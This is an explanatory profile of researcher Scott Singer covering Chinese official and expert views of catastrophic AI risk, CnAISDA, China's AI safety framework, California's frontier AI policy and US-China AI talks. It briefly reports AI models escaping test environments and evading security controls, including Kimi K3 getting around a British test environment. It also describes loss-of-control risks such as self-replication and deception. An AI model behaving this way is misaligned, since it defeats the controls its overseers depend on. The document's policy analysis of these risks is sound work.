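# Scott Singer on Chinese Views of AI Risk and California Frontier AI Policy

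## Scott Singer's roles and the policy setting

Scott Singer researches artificial intelligence (AI) policy and US-China relations. He is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and co-directs its China AI Initiative, which studies China's AI sector through Chinese-language sources and fieldwork. He writes about how Chinese officials and experts see the dangers of advanced AI, and what the US and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. He was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report on AI policy that informed the state's SB 53, the first US law on the development of the most capable AI models.

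Singer believes that concern about extreme AI risks is growing in China but still depends partly on what Chinese companies find in their own models. He thinks narrow talks between Washington and Beijing on those risks are worth holding, even while the two compete over the technology. He also thinks governments should make AI developers produce evidence about the safety of their systems and have outsiders check it.

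Singer explained parts of this in his own words in September 2026 in Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), where each author answers separately. Leaders of several AI companies had just called for slower development, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Singer thought the ministry's reaction "probably reflects geopolitical dynamics rather than a permanent stance", and that it could change as Chinese companies saw more signs of catastrophic risk. He also called tools for verifying companies' claims essential where there is little trust, but conceded that the science behind them is young.

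### Career

Singer trained in politics and economics. He earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Chicago, then a master's and a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, and he speaks Mandarin. Between 2020 and 2022 he wrote with various co-authors on the Milk Tea Alliance (an online pro-democracy movement in Asia), American diplomacy in Taiwan and Britain's relations with China. These early articles had little to do with AI. He also worked for the US State Department, the US Senate and a biotechnology start-up, according to the Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative's *Scott Singer*, an undated profile from his doctoral years.

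Singer came to AI through his doctorate. In his university profile, *Scott Singer*, which lists articles up to September 2022, he described research on how new technology moves security issues from the national to the individual level. He wanted to know what this implied for public opinion's influence on the development and regulation of frontier AI.

While at Oxford, Singer co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group that was running by December 2023. Another co-founder was Kayla Blomquist, a former US diplomat in China. Singer described the lab's purpose as reducing the risks that competition between the United States and China creates for third countries. The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (6 December 2023), a notice of a $252,000 grant for general support, described the aim more broadly as reducing global risk from that competition, with a particular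 focus on AI. The institute campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so one of the lab's early funders already had a strong view on a question the lab studies.

According to a biography on DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Singer joined Carnegie as a visiting scholar before finishing his doctorate. In June 2025 he signed the California report with Carnegie as his affiliation. In February 2026 he was one of the 24 members of the writing group for the second International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) produced with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, including China. Two more California documents followed in November 2026.

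By then Singer had his doctorate and his current post. The Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*, a biography from late 2026, adds that he convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. That work gives him access to people whose views rarely reach English-language readers, as well as a professional stake in the view that such dialogues are useful.

### Whose views the documents express

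Singer co-wrote most of his published work on AI, and the documents differ in how far their claims can be taken as his own views. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy, so its papers express only their authors' views, and a claim in a co-written paper belongs to everyone who signed it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has 23 named contributors. They present it as scholarly work that does not represent their institutions, and they decline to argue for or against any particular bill. Singer's name on the report is therefore not an endorsement of SB 53, which came later. The International AI Safety Report commits him to even less, because it makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of any one member of the writing group.

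Two documents from November 2026 are easy to confuse. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which Carnegie published on 10 November, has thirteen named authors and discusses how California should carry out SB 53. Eight days later the state released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's office credited four outside experts with advising on the report: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Singer is not on that list, though Carnegie's biography says he helped to conceive and draft the report. The proposals are the agency's, and helping to draft them does not show that Singer agrees with each one.

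### Terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. In March 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight examples, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three models from Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent). Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from AI, though SB 53's legal definition is narrower. Misuse is one possible cause. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

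Another route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its developers' control and they cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues class this as a malfunction because it needs no malicious user. By November 2026 the California governor's office was citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. An escape that developers can contain is not loss of control in this sense, but it makes the idea less hypothetical than it was when Singer began writing about it. Experts still disagree on how likely the severe outcomes are.

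That disagreement produces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Capabilities grow quickly but evidence about risk arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave society exposed. Singer's interest in making developers produce evidence is a response to this problem.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese documents usually call such models "open-source". Open release matters to the US–China debate because companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba have released leading models this way, and a safeguard that works on a company's own servers may not work on someone else's.

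Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1 and unofficial talks between experts Track 2. American and Chinese officials held a Track 1 meeting on AI in Geneva in 2024. By November 2026 the two countries were working on a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, which Brookings discussed that month at an event titled *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* Singer convenes Track 2 dialogues, whose participants cannot commit their governments to anything. Their influence depends on whether officials at home listen to them, and in China that depends on how policy gets made.

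### How China makes AI policy

Singer's colleagues at Carnegie work from Matt Sheehan's account of how China makes AI regulations. Sheehan, a senior fellow there, lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016 and later led research on Chinese technology at the think tank MacroPolo. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) traced finished rules back to the people who shaped them. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world creates a problem; the ideology of the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping, defines what sort of problem it is; scholars, companies and journalists argue over solutions; and the party and state bureaucracies write the rule. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

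China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see in an app, went through all four. It began with a party backlash in 2017 against ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms choose each reader's feed and so weakened the party's hold on public discussion. While officials were preparing the rule, academics and journalists documented how algorithms were pushing delivery workers into dangerous schedules, and the officials added protections for those workers. The regulation also set up a registry where developers must file information about their algorithms and a security self-assessment. Later rules on synthetic media and chatbots used the same registry.

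Sheehan found little sign in AI regulation up to 2023 that Xi decides everything of importance, though many foreign observers assume he does. Xi set the direction, for example by saying in 2018 that AI must be "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", and nobody in the system would contradict his stated wishes, but the details came from lower down. The Chinese word translated as "safe [or secure]", *anquan*, covers both safety and security. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern accidents, hackers, political stability or all of these, and a reader who sees only "AI safety" in English can easily mistake a rule about censorship for one about catastrophe.

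The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, was the lead agency for the first wave of rules. It put its concerns before the party's Central Committee, drafted the regulations with help from outside experts, and then brought in other ministries to co-sign. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security signed both the algorithm and the synthetic-media rules. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had been prominent in earlier plans and ethical principles, signed neither.

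Sheehan's paper does not cover TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. Standards fill in the technical detail that regulations leave out. In 2024, TC260 issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's official list of AI risks and responses.

Scientists and policy advisers do most of their work in the funnel's third layer. Sheehan singles out the China Academy for Information and Communication Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. He also names scholars such as Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. He found their debate "unusually lively and open" by Chinese standards, because the subject was technical and ministries had not yet taken fixed positions. The academy and the Tsinghua institute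 later joined CnAISDA, the network that presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes.

This gives some support to reading Chinese experts for early signs of policy, as Singer does. But Sheehan's cases were rules about online content, where the party's main aim was to control information, and he doubted whether the CAC would keep its leading role once regulators turned to frontier research. Experts were able to add protections for delivery drivers to a regulation, but this does not show that they can sway the leadership on catastrophic risk, where the economic and military stakes are much higher.

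### The American setting

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, adjusting the limits several times. The controls are meant to slow Chinese developers, who need such chips to train and run large models. They also affect discussions of AI risk, since Chinese officials can see an American proposal for restraint as another attempt at containment. Even so, CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) described the two governments in September as exploring ways to manage AI's dangers while competing over models, chips and supply chains.

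The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that addressed the most capable models, but his successor rescinded it. The federal government has since actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, though legislators in New York, Illinois and elsewhere have pursued bills like California's. California carries particular weight because it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by Governor Gavin Newsom's count.

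California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill SB 1047, failed when Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 computing operations to train, as Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have had to be able to shut those models down. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the development of models covered by the bill.

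Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring how a system is used. It would have held large models to strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not they were deployed in high-risk settings or given sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

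Newsom still accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and acknowledged that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did not act. A rule that misses small models can still be right for large ones, so the objection to thresholds is weaker than it looks. Bommasani and colleagues later called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". In September 2026, amid alarm over AI systems that had defeated security controls, Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill, including the shutdown requirement, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

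On the day of the veto Newsom also asked three academics and policy experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails". They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of Carnegie. Scholars from the three institutions did much of the writing, which is how Singer, a China specialist at Carnegie, became a lead writer alongside Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. In December the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), which promised a draft early in 2025, public comment and a final version by the summer. The group kept to that timetable, releasing its draft on 18 March 2025 and the final report on 17 June.

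## What Chinese policymakers and experts think about AI risk

For years, when Chinese officials spoke of AI safety, they mostly meant keeping AI systems from producing text or images that the Communist Party would censor. Catastrophic risk entered the discussion later, mainly through scientists. By August 2024, Sheehan saw "a significant shift" in how people in China's AI sector discussed safety, as he wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. Singer agrees that the discussion has changed. In much of his work on China, he examines how senior the officials who share the concern are, and whether companies have to do anything differently because of it.

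### Control and growth

Chinese leaders want both economic growth and political control from technology, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). How they balance the two depends on their confidence in Chinese AI and how well the economy is doing, and overall has little to do with catastrophe. They go easy on companies when they feel behind and tighten the rules when they feel strong. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four eras.

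| Era | Technology and economy | Example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Go, 2017 to early 2020 | Leaders want to catch up in AI; growth is around 6.5% a year | The 2017 national AI plan, which aimed at global leadership by 2030 and brought heavy investment but few rules |
| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | Chinese companies lead in facial recognition; growth reaches 8.4% in 2021 | The regulation on recommendation algorithms, which told platforms to promote "positive energy" |
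| Catch-Up, late 2022 to early 2025 | ChatGPT shows that China has fallen behind; growth drops to 3.1% in 2022 | The 2023 rules on generative AI, which regulators softened before issuing them |
| Crossroads, from early 2025 | DeepSeek restores confidence; the economy stays weak | The 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content |

The 2023 rules are the best example of this pattern. That April, the internet regulator, the CAC, published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. But youth unemployment was above 20%, and new US chip controls looked like a grave threat to Chinese AI. Scholars proposed changes in articles and at roundtables, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, included many of their suggestions. China's economic planning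 agency was the second to sign it, after the CAC, and signing that early is a mark of influence in the Chinese system.

In January 2025, the start-up DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones, and the leadership's confidence returned. But the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in a year. The two drivers now conflict, because confident leaders are more inclined to tighten control, while a weak economy gives them a reason not to. Singer and Sheehan saw signs of both effects. Provincial authorities were reportedly screening DeepSeek's potential investors, and some of its staff had surrendered their passports. Meanwhile, the central government was pushing AI into traditional industries through its "AI+" campaign.

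The theory is based on only four eras, and the first doesn't fit it well. Between 2017 and 2020 the economy was strong while leaders thought China was still catching up in AI, so the theory's drivers favored different policies. The authors attribute the light regulation of that period to the wish to catch up, but also acknowledge that rules for such new technology did not yet exist. The theory also explains how hard officials press companies better than it explains their interest in catastrophic risk, which grew during the Catch-Up Era while officials were relaxing other demands.

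### The scientists and CnAISDA

Some of China's most senior scientists now warn publicly about catastrophic risk from AI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has warned the UN Security Council of possible human extinction. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in *Science* that raised the prospect of an irreversible loss of control over AI.

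All three helped to build CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. The idea came from Britain and the United States, which announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The following June, several Chinese experts said at a conference that they would like one too. In July the party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared claiming that title.

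The result was a network of existing institutions, which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI and may be there to represent industry. By choosing a network, the government avoided having to pick one institution over the others.

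CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions of AI risk, and it also advises the government. The British and American institutes test companies' models, and the British one started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no budget or staff of its own, and it did no testing, though some of its members did. Its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

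CnAISDA's launch document was nonetheless ambitious. It called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and on warning levels to flag any system that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, they did not discuss whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

Singer and colleagues think that the scientists' concern is genuine but that the government probably backs them mainly to have a voice in international talks. They named the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home. The results were mixed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The conference also released an action plan with detailed safety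 proposals, but Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that convenes safety discussions, wrote in its newsletter *Special Edition* that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

CnAISDA may also lose its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a planned international AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation now exists and is based in Shanghai.

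### What companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models could and could not do, and to set up internal structures to keep them secure. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared these commitments with those made by sixteen companies from several countries at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Some of the language was identical, and he concluded that the Seoul pledges had probably inspired the Chinese ones. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed in Seoul.

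The Chinese text left out the central part of the Seoul pledges, which was to set "red lines", or levels of risk that a company should not cross, and to plan what the company would do if it reached one. Singer suggested that the government might see red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to show that it welcomed AI. The Chinese companies promised more on data security, and they included a line on the safety of open-source projects.

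Singer thought these promises might carry weight because an industry alliance under the industry ministry had organised them. The alliance's recommendations had already informed China's rules on algorithms and deepfakes. He also hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul pledges at the Paris summit, but only 01.AI and MiniMax did. In July 2025 DeepSeek and other signatories published accounts of how they had carried out the Chinese commitments. These accounts provide some information, but a company's description of its own safety work is weak evidence of its quality.

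### What the standards writers have said

China's most detailed official treatment of AI risk is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), a standards document that the committee revised as version 2.0 in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines the second version. TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. Its contributors came from government-linked institutes, universities, laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei, so it reflects what a broad group of advisers could agree on.

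The new version covers nearly thirty risks. The drafters wrote more about jobs, predicting a significant fall in demand for traditional labour. They also warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping such material out of training data.

The drafters gave open-weight models their first authoritative treatment as a source of risk. They pointed out that a flaw in a published model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can use such a model to train malicious ones. Their only remedy was to better assess how flaws spread, which does not address criminal use. Sheehan and Singer called this remedy unsatisfying but thought it mattered that the drafters had acknowledged the risks, because the government had generally supported open release.

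In version 1.0 of the framework, the drafters had already written that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. They proposed that humans keep the final say at critical stages, and that systems have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

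The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the US standards institute's voluntary risk guidance, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, use and scale. However, the first standards to take effect were about labelling AI-generated content, a long-standing party concern, so they do not show that the passages on loss of control will become rules as quickly.

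The framework is clearly aimed in part at foreign readers. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 both came with an official English translation, and the first was meant to support a Chinese diplomatic initiative on AI governance. Sheehan and Singer still believe the main audience is Chinese. The CAC chose to release version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Standards bodies had also used version 1.0 as a work plan. Version 3.0 was out by 23 September 2026, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered it as Xi prepared to meet President Trump.

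### What top leaders have said

In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

Xi Jinping was more specific at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), he said that AI must be "always under human control" and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI specifically. She was less sure what he meant, because Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference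 for domestic technology. She saw no clear sign that the leadership shares the main worry of AI safety researchers abroad, that a system might pursue goals its developers never intended.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group linked the change in tone to China's success. While Chinese models lagged, leaders could treat the dangers of the most advanced systems as distant. Now that the models are near the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI globally has to engage with other countries' concerns. Lu left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

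Some of the concern is about American systems. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. This concern does not imply a worry that Chinese developers could lose control of their own models.

### How deep does the concern go?

Sceptics think that Beijing cares mostly about spreading AI through the economy and controlling information, and that its safety talk is largely diplomacy. They have good evidence, because CnAISDA focuses on international engagement and does no testing, the companies' commitments contain no red lines, and concerns about political content have driven most of the binding rules. Standards work also favours adoption. By November 2026, China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart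 cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026).

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responded to Singer by name. The project, which studies Chinese media and political language, supported dialogue on catastrophic risks but warned that the party's political goals severely constrain Chinese companies and scientists. It added that parts of what the Chinese state regards as AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. CAC audits of language models, for instance, focus on whether the models answer politically sensitive questions acceptably, so a model could pass an audit and still help someone build a weapon.

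The opposite criticism is that Chinese concern is stronger than Singer allows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, collected evidence for this view in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Its strongest evidence is that senior officials have raised the risks. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that humans must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries could bring on a "gray rhino", a huge and obvious danger that people ignore. Together with Xi's speech, these remarks show that the theme has lasted for years and reached the top leadership, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few scientists are speaking for themselves. But the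 officials made most of these remarks to international audiences, and MIRI does not compare them with what the government requires of companies.

Singer's view lies between the two. In October 2025 he and Sheehan wrote that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk" in both rhetoric and practice. They added that its growing attention to technical detail might give its talk of safety real weight.

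The actions of Chinese institutions support that view better than they support either rival. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work is the strongest evidence that Chinese concern about AI risk goes beyond statements. In July 2025 the laboratory published tests of leading models in seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It set yellow lines as early warnings and red lines at which development or deployment should stop. No model crossed a red line, though the testers could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The companies' commitments lack thresholds of this kind, and the laboratory's thresholds do not bind any company.

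Other voluntary testing is also growing. The industry ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reported that in 2026 the academy invited companies to register their models for testing and promised to publish the results. A separate state-led benchmark, which Chen (2026) described in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, covers more ordinary problems such as data leaks and false answers.

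An incident in August 2026 showed the need for such testing. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. The next month Concordia AI reported that another leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had come out in stages, which may mean that some developers are becoming more careful about release.

Binding rules have changed less. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the subjects of China's 2026 rules as AI agents, companion services, synthetic media and content labels, all of them applications. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the final regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, but that regulators softened several other requirements. One would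 expect this mix from the two opposing drivers Singer and Sheehan describe.

The rules that come closest to addressing catastrophic risk are the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reported that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. But the guidelines cover agents in everyday use, and in July Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest.

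In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said it was preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated news digest, includes no text or timetable for either. If the standards require developers to test their most capable models for loss of control before release, the case that Singer underrates Chinese concern will be much stronger.

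## Whether the United States and China can usefully talk about AI risk

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to open a dialogue six months earlier in San Francisco, according to researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials described the Geneva meeting as the first of several, but they never held a second, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

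Singer explained why the Geneva talks failed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), which Carnegie published on 13 May, the day before President Trump met Xi in Beijing. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, but the Chinese delegation was made up of foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

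Other accounts also describe a clash. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". But News Times reports that US officials wanted to discuss China's own misuse of AI as well as shared dangers, which gave the Chinese some reason to be defensive. Sending engineers instead of diplomats might not have made the meeting succeed.

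Biden and Xi did reach one agreement in Peru that November: humans, not AI, would control the use of nuclear weapons. It took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank. Eighteen months later, neither government had added any detail to it.

### Singer's proposal

Singer thought a better conversation had become possible by May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to do the same soon. Criminals or terrorists could use a model from either country to cause harm anywhere. China had also begun to invest in safety. Singer cited Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called similar to Anthropic's. The tests show that Chinese scientists could hold such a conversation, but they don't show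 whether the officials who attend would want to.

Singer would limit the talks to extreme risks and begin with how to test models for them. He compares these tests to car crash tests, but AI tests are still immature and mostly unstandardised. Models also change after release, because developers update them and users discover new abilities. One practical topic would be how to organise "red teams", the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem before release.

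Neither side should reveal the prompts it uses to get sensitive data out of a model, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. Singer wants the US government to prepare with the leading AI companies, which know their products best and can warn officials against giving away trade or security secrets. He adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind. Other countries would have to join later, since some protections, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, only work if they are global.

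Deciding what to share is hard, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), Sheehan wrote that Americans should probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If technical exchanges proved too risky, officials could discuss testing in more general terms, though that might add little to what researchers already publish.

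Sheehan thinks talks also help each government learn about the other. American officials cannot take China's word that it is testing for a danger, but a detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it, which helps in predicting what it will do. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risk for its own security and any binding agreement is a bonus. He also thinks Americans could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models. The governments could leave less sensitive subjects to Track 2 dialogues like the ones Singer convenes.

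### Chips for safety

Some Chinese participants in Geneva hoped to discuss chips, and the obvious trade would be for Washington to loosen its controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. Singer rejects this trade, and he calls a grand bargain to ease the whole AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". His article gives little argument for either position, but Sheehan does argue against the trade. He says that making AI safe takes sustained effort on a changing problem, and that a government that does it only as a concession will do it badly. If Chinese officials want only concessions, he thinks the United States should walk away. The trade would also be lopsided, because Washington could not take back the chips if China neglected its promises.

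Many people in China see export controls and AI risk as part of the same subject. Mark Beall wrote in Townhall (2026) about meeting Communist Party advisers, heads of AI laboratories and security strategists. They complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power and the blacklisting of companies, and only afterwards asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall took this as a sign that American pressure was working. China Economic Net, a Chinese state outlet, welcomed the AI dialogue in its commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) but warned that technology and trade barriers would leave less room for cooperation.

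A few Americans favour a wide deal too. A commentary from the Daily Caller News Foundation suggested that China would regulate AI research more strictly if it did not fear American supremacy, so the two presidents could settle exports from Taiwan, the balance of power and rules for self-improving AI together. Such a deal would address Beijing's motives, which talks about testing methods do not, but it would make progress on AI depend on some of the hardest disputes between the two countries.

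Trump has sometimes encouraged hopes of a trade. After the Beijing summit he said that chips had not come up, then that they had, and that "something could happen on that". Researchers at Fudan University read the mixed messages as ambivalence in Washington.

Later events support Singer's view that China will talk without a concession on chips. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that US trade representative Jamieson Greer kept export controls off the agenda in September. China still took part, even though US agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, and three days later Xi met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury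 Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could get under licence. If China doesn't want those chips, offering more of them would gain the United States little. China might still make large concessions for better chips, and so far it has not promised any major concession without getting something in return.

### Too little, or too narrow?

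Some sceptics support the talks but expect less from them. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, doubts that Beijing will negotiate in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recommends narrow talks combined with the strongest possible pressure through export controls. His position differs from Singer's mainly in relying more on pressure.

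The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, advises Washington to talk with Beijing but not sign any agreement. Its *AI Dialogue with China* contrasts AI with the battleships of the 1920s, whose tonnage inspectors could measure. A model's size is a poor guide to its abilities, and a laboratory that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. This is a strong argument against a treaty, but Singer's May proposal does not include one. R Street's complaint about who attends the talks is more relevant to him. Beijing sent diplomats instead of engineers to the Biden-era talks, and the Trump administration seemed to be making the same mistake.

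Others want a larger agenda. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to use their September talks to discuss slowing AI development, because important groups might not take the idea seriously until a government did. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Tech insiders are building bunkers* called for a strong treaty to end a race that could lead to humans losing control of AI. CNAS favoured talks on military AI, where it thought the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without holding back innovation much.

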